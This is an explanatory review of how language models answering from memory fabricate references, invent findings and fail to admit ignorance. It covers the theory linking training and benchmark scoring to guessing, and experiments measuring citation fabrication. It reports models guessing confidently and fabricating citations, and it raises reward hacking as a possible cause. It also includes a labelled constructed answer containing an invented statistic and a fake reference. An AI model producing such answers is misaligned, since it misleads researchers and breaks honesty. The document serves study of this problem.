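# Language models as research assistants without search: fabricated references, invented findings and unadmitted ignorance

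## What is tested when a model answers a scientific question from memory

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and scientists use them to summarise literature, suggest references and answer questions outside their own specialism. Most of these assistants can now search the web, but when the search tool is off, missing or unused, the model has to answer from what it learned in training. This is called closed-book answering, which *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) defines in the usual way as working from the question alone, without outside documents or retrieval (fetching documents from a database or the web).

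A model answering from memory can go wrong in three ways that matter to a researcher: it may cite a paper that does not exist, report a result that no study found, or answer when it should have said "I don't know". All three are often called hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes hallucination as plausible falsehood stated with confidence. Using one term for all three errors obscures the differences between them. For example, a grader with a search engine can catch a non-existent paper in a minute but may never catch an invented result.

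### How the text comes about

Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, such as web pages, books, articles and forum posts. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts the next piece of that text well. A second stage of training teaches it to follow instructions. The parameters then stay fixed. They contain no library of papers for the model to open and read, although it can reproduce passages that appeared many times in its training text.

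The unit of prediction is the token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, put the average at about three quarters of an English word. Given a question, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the slightly longer text. For a question *q* and an answer made of the tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

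P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *q*) = P(*x*₁ | *q*) × P(*x*₂ | *q*, *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *q*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the text before it. True statements often get a high probability because the training text repeats many of them, which is why models are right as often as they are. But no factor represents whether a statement is true, and the program never consults a database. Sharpton and colleagues explain that the same process produces accurate and made-up sentences with equal fluency.

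A language model outputs one token at a time, but it can plan later words in advance. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports experiments on Claude, the company's own model, in which a rhyme word was already active inside the model before it began the line leading up to that word. Planning of this kind could make a false reference more coherent, but it doesn't involve looking the reference up.

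### Why references are easy to imitate

A reference has a rigid layout of surnames and initials, year, title, journal, volume and page numbers. In any given research field, each part has a set of likely entries. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, describe how models combine real author names, plausible titles and well-known venues that tend to occur together. Once a model has begun a reference, it has to supply a volume number, and almost any small number will look right.

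In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing technique that sorts customers by how recently, how often and for how much they buy. The model returned a reference in correct bibliographic form. It gave the title as "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", where CLV stands for customer lifetime value, and the authors as Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora. It placed the paper in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, 2010, volume 12, issue 1, pages 1 to 10.

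There is no such paper, but many of its pieces are real:

- **The first two authors.** Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan published together in 2007, with Vijay Mahajan, on the emotions that product design evokes. That has nothing to do with RFM. The initials in the generated reference, P. and B., are wrong for both of them.
- **The start of the title.** Peter Fader, Bruce Hardie and Ka Lok Lee published an article in 2005 whose title begins "RFM and CLV: Using" and goes on to "iso-value curves". The rest of the generated title is false. (P. and B. happen to be the initials of Fader and Hardie. That may be chance.)
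- **The journal.** It exists, give or take a comma. Its volume 14 appeared in 2013, so a volume 12 dated 2010 is about right.
- **The rest.** Niimi names no origin for Sciandra and Sikora, and classes the numerical details as fictitious.

Niimi found these origins by comparing the output with the real literature. Nobody traced them inside the model, so it is a reasonable but unproven inference that GPT-4.1 blended these particular papers. The example does show that recognising a name does little to help a reader judge a reference. A marketing scholar might know Chitturi and the journal and half remember the title, and each recognition would make the reference seem more trustworthy.

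### The three failures and their neighbours

A *fabricated reference* is one whose title matches no existing publication. The marketing reference is fabricated by this definition, even if many of its parts are genuine. Researchers who check references by machine have to decide how close a match must be. Xu and colleagues score the similarity of titles by counting character edits, and treat a reference as invalid if its best match scores 0.9 or lower. This allows for a difference of a word or two in a long title. Only 0.4% of the references they took from real papers scored that low.

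In a *metadata error*, the paper exists but the authors, year, journal or identifier are wrong. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorts false references from conference papers into types, and one type, "partial attribute corruption", includes both metadata errors and fabricated references. One of Ansari's examples gives the true title of a paper on testing language models but drops two authors, adds someone who had no part in it, and names the wrong conference, so it is a metadata error. Another lists nine engineers who did publish together in 2020, but none of their papers has the title given, so by the title test the reference is fabricated. Studies draw this line in different places, which is one reason their figures can be hard to compare. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, point out that one paper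 may exist as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, each with its own correct details, so a mismatch with one version doesn't prove that the reference is wrong.

A model can also cite a real paper correctly but attach it to a claim the paper does not support, an error that a title search will not reveal. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, used two language models to compare cited papers with the claims citing them. The estimated share of existing references that pointed to the wrong paper was 15.9% with one model and 10.6% with the other. Partial support is even more common. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which 50–90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported by their own sources.

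The second failure concerns findings. An *unsourced finding* is a specific result, number or study outcome stated as fact without a source that a reader could check. It may well be true. An *invented finding* is one that no study reported, whether it has no source or is attributed to a false one. A true result without a citation is poorly documented, and a reader who treats every uncited number as invented will discard good information.

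An invented finding also differs from what we would call an honest mistake in a person. A model may repeat a result that later work overturned, or make an error when converting milligrams to micrograms. Those errors involve a real study, so a reader can find out what went wrong. The distinction is less clear when the training text itself contains inventions. Ansari traced one non-existent computer-vision paper, cited at a 2025 conference, to the reference list of another group's preprint, whose later versions corrected it. Ansari suggests that the model picked up the error from there. That may be right, but two groups using similar tools could also have got the same false reference independently.

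The third failure is answering when the model should have abstained. *Abstention* means declining to answer or admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models what "PGGB" stands for. One answered with a term from statistics, another with an investment fund, and the third with "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included a request for context or an admission of ignorance. They attribute this to training and common scoring rules that reward guessing. Models can abstain, however. Anthropic's researchers found a mechanism in Claude that makes it decline by default, but a name that is merely familiar can wrongly switch this mechanism off.

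*Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) proposes that a model should answer if a document in its training data directly contains the answer, and otherwise say "I don't know". Applying this standard requires access to the training data, which outsiders seldom have for commercial models. The standard is also demanding, because a fact that occurred once among billions of sentences may have left no usable trace in the model. The alternative is to expect the model to abstain when the likelihood that its answer is right falls below some threshold.

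A model that refuses on safety grounds to explain how to make a pathogen more transmissible may still have all the relevant facts. A study that counts such refusals as admissions of ignorance will overstate how readily the model acknowledges the limits of its knowledge.

### A constructed example

The following question and answer are constructed; no model produced them. Suppose that a botanist asks whether street lighting changes the sugar content of evening primrose nectar, and that nothing in the model's training data settles the matter. The answer runs:

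> (1) Evening primrose flowers open around dusk, and hawkmoths are among their pollinators. (2) Plants within ten metres of a street lamp produce nectar with 18% less sugar than plants in the dark. (3) "Street lighting and nectar quality in *Oenothera biennis*" (Halvorsen, K., & Okoye, T., 2017, *Functional Ecology*, 31(6), 1204–1212) gives an overview. (4) The effect is well established and does not depend on the type of lamp.

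Sentence 1 is true, and its lack of a source is harmless here. Sentence 2 contains the invented finding, an 18% figure that comes from no study. Sentence 3 contains the fabricated reference. The journal is real and the volume fits the year, but the article and its two authors are made up. In sentence 4, the model calls the matter settled and adds a detail about lamps. It should have admitted to the botanist, preferably at the start, that it had no measurement to go on.

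Without looking anything up, a grader can see quite a lot in this answer, nearly all of it favourable. It is on topic, well written and consistent with itself, and it contains a precise number and a complete reference. A careful grader will notice that sentence 2 has no citation and that the answer never expresses doubt. These are warning signs, but a correct answer by a confident expert might show both.

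The rest has to be looked up, and references are the easiest part to check. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) observes that a cited work either exists or doesn't, whereas false claims buried in long text are hard to study at scale. Even so, a hasty check can mislead. Ansari describes references whose links work but open a different paper, which may satisfy a grader who only checks that an article appears. A failed search doesn't prove fabrication either, because no database is complete. When Xu and colleagues ran 2.2 million published references through their software, it flagged 2,530 as unmatched. Sixteen people spent about a month checking those by hand and confirmed 739 as invalid.

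The 18% is much harder to check. A grader can confirm it by finding a study with that result, but a failed search is less conclusive, because the figure might be in a thesis or a supplementary table. To judge sentence 4, the grader needs to know the state of the field and whether the model had grounds for an answer. Asking the question again can help a little. Sharpton and colleagues recommend regenerating a response several times and comparing different models, since disagreement flags a claim for checking. Agreement is only weak evidence that the claim is true.

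### What different kinds of evidence can answer

No single method covers all of this. Mathematical arguments can show why a program trained and scored in a certain way will guess, but not how often a particular model will guess about a topic such as nectar. Researchers test references directly by requesting hundreds of them, looking each one up and reporting a *fabrication rate*, the share of references (in some studies, of responses) that turn out to be fabricated. Others study why a model recalls one paper correctly and garbles another. Niimi, for instance, compares accuracy with how often the paper has been cited.

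Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, can count invented findings and failures to admit ignorance if someone has established the right answers beforehand. Running the same questions with and without search shows how many of these errors come from the lack of search. Experts can grade what no database covers, such as whether sentence 4 fairly describes the field. Polished presentation may sway them as it does other readers, so some experiments change the presentation, for example by adding a source, and measure how much the score changes. Audits of published papers count the fabricated references that authors, reviewers and editors missed, but not those caught before publication.

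## The mathematical argument that training and scoring produce guesses

There is a mathematical case for expecting language models to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, made it in a preprint of September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. (Of the four authors, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang have worked for OpenAI; Santosh Vempala is at Georgia Tech.)

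The argument has two parts. The first is a set of theorems showing that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, can give the model a tendency to state falsehoods even when the training text contains none. The second is that most of the tests developers use to compare finished models give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing raises the score.

### From checking statements to writing them

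Deciding whether a statement is true is a classification problem, like deciding whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, and researchers know a good deal about why classifiers fail. Kalai and colleagues show that any language model can be used to classify statements as true or false, and that a model that does this badly must also write falsehoods.

Take all the plausible texts that a model might produce and divide them into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*. Assume, generously, that the training text contains only valid ones. Now set an "is it valid?" test. Half of its items come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. To use the language model as the classifier, look up the probability it gives each item. If that is higher than 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, count the item as accepted, and otherwise as rejected.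 Theorem 1 then states:

err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

- err is the probability that a text written by the model is an error.
- errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong.
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong and few to be right.
- δ measures miscalibration. Add up the probability that the model gives to all texts above the cut-off, do the same with their true probability in the source of the training text, and take the difference.

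The factor of 2 arises because half the test consists of false statements and half of valid ones from the training source. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the classifier accepts it only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice as much. If the classifier rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the training source, they make up 5% of the test. When δ is small, about 10% of what the model writes must also lie below the cut-off. The few valid statements there each have a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so nearly all of that 10% must be false.

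Suppose a woman's birthday is missing from a model's training text, and the model has to name a date. One date is valid and 364 are errors. With no information about which date is right, the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test, so errᵢᵢᵥ is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The theorem therefore guarantees an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

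### What calibration does in the proof

A model that always writes "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and the theorem's δ term accounts for this case. If people who write about this woman's birthday always give the date, a model that always abstains puts all its probability on a text they never write. Then δ is 1, and the theorem's lower bound on the error rate falls below zero.

The argument needs a reason to expect a small δ after pretraining. Pretraining adjusts a model to make the training text as probable as possible. If the texts above the cut-off had too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve the fit. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment should end up with δ near zero. This is a weak form of calibration, like requiring a weather forecaster's average forecast to match the average frequency of rain. The preprint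 includes some evidence for it in real models, reprinting OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards.

### Facts that appear once

Theorem 1 leaves open which statements a model will classify badly. For one kind, the *Nature* article gives an answer that depends only on the training text. It calls them arbitrary facts: each question has a single correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, so that no rule or pattern reveals it. Let *N* be the number of training examples, and let sr, the singleton rate, be the number of questions answered exactly once in them, divided by *N*. Theorem 3 states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

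err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*꜀| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where min|*E*꜀| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays).

Facts seen once matter because they help to estimate how much the training text has left out. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net belong to species caught only once, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species. In the same way, the once-seen share estimates how often a question will concern a fact that the model never saw. The proof in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues relies on the answers to unseen questions having no influence on training. Those answers can therefore be treated as if they were drawn at random after training ended, and no model can predict that draw.

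The theorem therefore does not show that models get once-seen facts wrong. The supplement constructs a calibrated model that memorises every fact it has seen, even once, and picks at random for the rest. Its error rate is almost exactly the once-seen share, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum in this setting. Kalai and Vempala reached a similar conclusion in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), for a simpler version without questions or abstention.

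"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This wording is looser than the theorem, which uses the share of birthday statements rather than the share of people. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements are about people whose birthdays are mentioned only once, the share is 20%, however few people the other 800 statements cover. The example also leaves out the theorem's correction terms. Even with δ at zero, they reduce the guaranteed minimum from 20% to about 8% if the training text has a million birthday statements, and to about 19% if it has a billion. For country capitals, the bound is close to zero because training text repeats them so often, and models rarely get them wrong.

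Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control. (Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for its journal.) They trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on samples of 10,000 film records, and varied how many records appeared just once. As the once-seen share rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. A slope of one half is compatible with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Two sizes each of the language models T5 and GPT-2, fine-tuned on synthetic biographies, showed the same tendency. But the coefficients varied so much between kinds of model that Miao and Kearns defend only the direction of the effect, so the 20% example shouldn't be used to forecast the error rate of a commercial system.

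### From birthdays to rarely cited papers

References fit the theorem's assumptions only loosely, so its bound does not establish that if a fifth of the papers in a field appear once in the training text, at least a fifth of references will be wrong. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, describes the original framework as assuming that no reliable signal separates true statements from false ones outside the observed text. References do have such signals, since a paper's title reflects its subject and its journal reflects its field. Volume and page numbers are closer to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, but getting them wrong produces a metadata error, not a fabricated reference. The theorem also assumes that users ask about things in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Specialists ask about obscure things more often than that, which should raise the error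 rate.

Kalai and colleagues do not apply the bound to references. They expect few papers to appear only once in the training data, since authors publicise their work on web pages, CVs and publication servers, and other papers cite it. Models fabricate references anyway, and Kalai and colleagues suggest this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

The paper's simplest example of a poor model is the trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of" in both cases. It therefore can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind", and will be wrong at least half the time however much text it is trained on. It takes experiments, such as those comparing recall with citation counts, to find out whether something similar happens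 with obscure papers.

The theorem may apply better to invented findings than to fabricated references. An 18% drop in nectar sugar might appear only in one results table, even if dozens of papers cite the study. Such numbers are not wholly arbitrary, though. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) repeats Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary facts and systematic ones, which follow from underlying rules. A model trained on enough plant physiology might get the direction of an effect right and still have no basis for the 18%.

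### Why guessing pays on a test

Post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, could in principle also teach it to decline to answer. The second part of the argument is meant to explain why models still guess.

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", guessing never lowers the score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the preprint, again uses the example of a birthday. Naming a date at random has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, and abstaining has none. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains.

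Now let a wrong answer cost *L* points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. That is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if *p* is greater than

*t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

Suppose a model has a reference in mind that is 60% likely to be right. Whether it should give the reference depends entirely on the penalty:

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
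|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.60 − 1.20 = −0.60 | abstain |
| 9 | 90% | 0.60 − 3.60 = −3.00 | abstain |

The row for *L* = 1 is the net score, correct answers minus wrong ones. A scientist who would lose a day to a false reference might prefer the row for *L* = 9. (The preprint misprints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2. The formula gives 3.)

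Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to score replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some issues, such as hallucinations, gets a 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer.

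Their remedy is the *open rubric*, a question that states its own scoring rule, for instance that errors cost three points or, equivalently, that abstaining earns 75% credit. With a closed rubric, the model has to answer without knowing the penalty. Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams. The new part of the proposal is to state them in the question, and to do so in the main benchmarks instead of building more specialised hallucination tests.

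### The experiment with SimpleQA

To test this, they used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, which describes a later version, the question writers chose the original questions to be difficult for GPT-4, so error rates on SimpleQA overstate those for everyday questions.

The scoring rule changes which of two OpenAI models ranks higher on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer most of the questions. Accuracy puts o4-mini first, while the net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) puts GPT-5-mini far ahead, at −4.8 against −56.2. One of SimpleQA's existing measures already favours GPT-5-mini. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* lists an F-score, which combines accuracy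 with the share of attempted answers that are correct. Calculated from the same figures, it is about 23% for GPT-5-mini and 21% for o4-mini. However, developers and journalists tend to quote the accuracy.

The main experiment used four frontier models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The published code, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the procedure kept the first answer; if not, it returned "I don't know". The experiment tested whether this safeguard would raise or lower a model's score.

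When the questions included no scoring rule, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models, by 3 to 13 percentage points. Grok 4 dropped from 49% to 36%, though its wrong answers fell from about 47% to 15%. A developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the questions stated a rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested. The improvement at *L* = 0 is less impressive because abstaining is pointless there, so the researchers used a different procedure in which the model chose the better of its two answers.

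Stating the penalty also helped without the safeguard. At *L* = 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.43 to 0.46. But at *L* = 3 and *L* = 9 all four models scored below zero, even when the question spelled out the penalty. They would have done better to answer "I don't know" 4,326 times. The scores for unstated penalties, worked out here from the article's rounded figures for *L* = 0 and *L* = 1, give an idea of the size of the problem:

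| Model, no safeguard, penalty unstated | Correct | Wrong | Score at *L* = 3 | Score at *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | −0.1 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | −0.8 | −3.5 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | −0.9 | −3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | −0.5 | −2.3 |

A researcher who tells a model to answer only if it is 90% sure should get fewer guesses, but the remaining answers will not be 90% reliable.

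### Whether the bound survives post-training

Theorem 1 holds for any model, including finished assistants, but post-training can make δ large, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. The preprint therefore describes hallucinations as inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and output "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate.

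Miscalibration can reduce errors in practice. Miao and Kearns introduced it deliberately by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in training, and the hallucination rate of their smallest T5 model fell by roughly 40%. In their GPT-2 models, late repetition made hallucination worse, and only early repetition helped. So under the bound, a large δ allows a lower error rate but doesn't guarantee one.

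Post-training appears to make fabricated references more common. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open models at successive stages of training on 900 questions about research papers and court cases. For real but rarely cited works, the estimated share of responses with a fabricated reference rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in finished ones. This is partly because base models seldom cite anything. The base version of OLMo 2, for example, gave a reference in 5.3% of its responses, compared with 76% for the finished version.

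Most of the rise came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, before the stages that reward it for preferred or correct ones. This weakens the idea that rewards teach models to fabricate. Imitating well-referenced answers without the knowledge behind them could be enough to teach it. Naboulsi also fairly criticizes the theory for naming both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating them empirically. Naboulsi tried to separate them but did not find the predicted pattern, a steeper rise for obscure works than for well-known ones. The study's conclusion about incentives is "possibly, but not proven", because Naboulsi never changed the reward during training.

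### Whether developers train for the criticised scores

Other researchers changed the reward, and their results support the scoring argument. *TruthRL* (2025) found that abstention quickly fell to nearly zero when it scored the same as a wrong answer, but a meaningful share of abstentions remained when they scored between wrong and right answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave an already trained model a point for any answer that was correct or openly uncertain. After this training, the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual recall, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

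Penalties for wrong answers can also make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) trained a small Llama model with the net score as its reward (+1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer). Early in training, the model's attempts at a hard question often included no correct answer, so abstaining scored highest. The model then abstained more and more while its accuracy fell.

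These experiments show what a right-or-wrong reward does, but not that companies use one or that leaderboards lead them to. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores throughout development, including when they select data and designs, and point out that Google and OpenAI publish results on many of the benchmarks in their survey. That is reasonable circumstantial evidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the work, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical", and the later *Nature* experiment does not provide the missing evidence because it involved no model training. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

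The incentive to guess does not seem decisive. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than its predecessor on SimpleQA, and the *Nature* article takes its example of a net score from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Companies have to satisfy customers, who complain about false answers, as well as compete on leaderboards.

### Long answers with many claims

The theory classifies every response as correct, wrong or abstaining, but a research answer may contain twenty claims, several references and a few hedges. The preprint counts such an answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, though it acknowledges that degrees of error would be more natural.

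The strict rule can require a model to withhold an answer that most scientists would rather have. If an answer makes twenty independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, it has only a 36% chance of being free of error. The model should therefore withhold it even at *L* = 1, although on average nineteen of the twenty claims are true.

Scoring claim by claim makes more sense. With *L* = 3, a model should leave out any claim that is less than 75% likely to be right and keep the others. But someone has to decide what counts as one claim, how heavily to penalize an invented finding compared with a wrong page number, and how to score "probably around 18%". SimpleQA avoids these decisions by asking for single facts. The Decoder reported that SimpleQA's creators left open whether a model's performance on short answers predicts its performance on longer ones.

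The incentive to guess can easily return in a long answer, depending on the rubric. If a grader awards points for each correct statement and deducts none for false ones, *L* = 0 again for every claim, and adding a doubtful finding can raise the score but can't lower it.

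## Experiments that ask models for references

Walters and Wilder made an early measurement of how often models fabricate references, in *Fabrication and Errors in the Bibliographic Citations Generated by ChatGPT* (2023). They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked the 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Both models are long out of date, but researchers still use the method, with much larger samples. For *Evaluating the Integrity of LLM-Generated Citations* (2026), Picazo-Sanchez and Ortiz-Martin collected 74,196 references from nine models.

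Most of the evidence used here comes from four later experiments. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from a published passage and asked models to fill the gap. Xu and colleagues asked for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in 40 fields of computer science. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked for lists of at least eight papers on topics from concrete corrosion to vaccine design. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked for whole literature reviews on three mental disorders.

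In these experiments, fabrication rates for individual models range from 10% to 98%. Some of that range reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from differences in the tasks and in how each team defined fabrication.

### Checking whether a reference exists

Software usually checks each reference by splitting it into title, authors, journal and year, searching several bibliographic indexes for the title, and testing whether the best match is close enough. Linardon and colleagues did all of this by hand, and for doubtful references they also looked through the cited journal issue.

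| Study | Where the team searched | Rule for a real reference | Errors found in a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex, Google Scholar | title similarity of at least 0.90, confirmed by a person | no figure for this experiment |
| Xu and colleagues | DBLP, Google Scholar, general web search | title similarity above 0.90 | 0 of 400 accepted references, 8 of 400 rejected ones |
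| Naser | Crossref, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar | at least 80 points out of 100 for title, authors and year | 0 of 75 accepted references; for rejected ones, see below |
| Linardon and colleagues | Google Scholar, Scopus, PubMed, WorldCat, publishers' sites | title and authors both match closely | no figure |

Naser's rule differs most from the others. The score is

60 × *T* + 20 × *A* + 20 × *Y*

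where *T* is the number of words that the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words in both together, *A* is the overlap between the author lists, and *Y* is the agreement between the years. All three run from 0 to 1. Naser calls a score of 80 or more "confirmed" and a score of 65 to 79 "probable".

Suppose a model gives the exact title of a real paper but invents the authors and gets the year wrong. Xu and colleagues would accept this reference because the title matches. Topaz and colleagues would also say it names a real paper, but would record the authors and year as errors. The reference scores 60 points under Naser's rule and counts as hallucinated. Linardon and colleagues would probably call it fabricated because the authors don't match. It is a metadata error under the title test.

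The cut-off affects the results even more than the formula does. To test the scores, Naser had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model with web search, look up 75 references from each band. It found all 75 of the confirmed references, 71 of the 75 probable ones, and 8 of the 75 that scored below 65. Nearly all the probable references therefore seem to be real, yet Naser's main results count them as hallucinated. They make up 16,939 of the study's 69,557 references, and counting them as real cuts the overall hallucination rate from 41.7% to 17.4%. The lower figure is probably nearer the truth, though it depends on a small model's checks.

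The best available accuracy figure for Topaz and colleagues' method comes from their earlier audit of published papers, which searched the same four indexes. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the automated check had a precision of 91%, so about one flag in eleven was wrong. In the newer experiment, people also reviewed every close match. That removes false matches, but a real paper missing from all four indexes would still be flagged as fabricated.

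Looking up references in indexes can also fail badly. When Naboulsi compared the lookup results with labels assigned by hand, the two agreed on only 46% of the sample. The software could not distinguish works that don't exist from works missing from its indexes, or check whether a real work supported the claim. Naboulsi therefore passed the doubtful references to a language model with web search.

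### Models as checkers

A researcher might ask a second model whether a reference is real. Xu and colleagues tested this on 13 models, using 50 valid and 50 invalid references from their audit of published papers. They presented the references one at a time, with search and step-by-step reasoning switched on. The models were right 38% of the time on average, while random guessing would have given 50%. Only Baidu's ERNIE did better than chance, scoring 56% by rejecting all 50 invalid references and 44 of the 50 valid ones.

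Ignorance alone can't explain a score of 38%, because guessing should give about 50%. On average, the models correctly identified 30% of the valid references and 46% of the invalid ones. If every reply was a clear yes or no, they accepted 54% of the invalid references but only 30% of the valid ones. Something in the test seems to have biased the models towards wrong answers.

Unusable replies are one possible cause. Xu and colleagues don't say how they scored them in this test, and counting them as wrong could push accuracy below chance. But the pattern across models doesn't fit this explanation well. Claude 4 followed the required output format in every request of the main experiment, yet it was the least accurate checker, at 27%. ByteDance's Seed followed the format in fewer than half of its requests and scored 47%.

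The wording of the question may matter more. The prompt requires the model to judge whether the title, authors, year and venue are all accurate, but the audit software compared only titles. A model that rejected a real paper because the reference gave the wrong year would be following the prompt but might be marked wrong.

The choice of references could have had a similar effect. Some invalid references in the audit are slightly garbled versions of famous titles, which a model will tend to accept. The 50 valid examples may have been unusually hard. If they came from the 1,301 references that the audit software flagged but people later found by hand, they were obscure or oddly formatted. Because the 38% comes from these 100 references and this prompt, it is a poor estimate of how well models check references in general.

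Models check references much better when they are given the real record. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes a system that retrieves the most similar publication and has a language model compare it with the reference, field by field. The system sorted references into exact matches, minor errors and major errors with 88.9% accuracy. It was more accurate than GPT, Claude and Gemini models working alone, even with web search. The test set was a held-out part of 982 physics references in which the researchers had introduced the errors. Naturally occurring errors may be harder to classify.

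### Filling one gap in a biomedical passage

Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published papers in ten biomedical fields and replaced one reference in each with a placeholder. They asked 26 models from eight developers to supply the missing reference's title, authors, journal, year and either a PubMed number or a DOI, the permanent code that publishers assign to an article. No model could search the web. Repeated runs with two versions of the prompt produced 24,518 usable responses.

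A response counted as verifiable if its title matched a real paper and at least one identifier led to that paper. If the title matched a real paper but no identifier led to that paper, the response counted as a partial match.

| Model | Verifiable | Partial match | Fabricated | Declined | Authors right, among verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 3.5% | 18.5% | 0.3% | 78.7% |
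| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 7.8% | 13.0% | 2.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 9.4% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4% | 10.7% | 43.9% | 0.0% | 21.6% |
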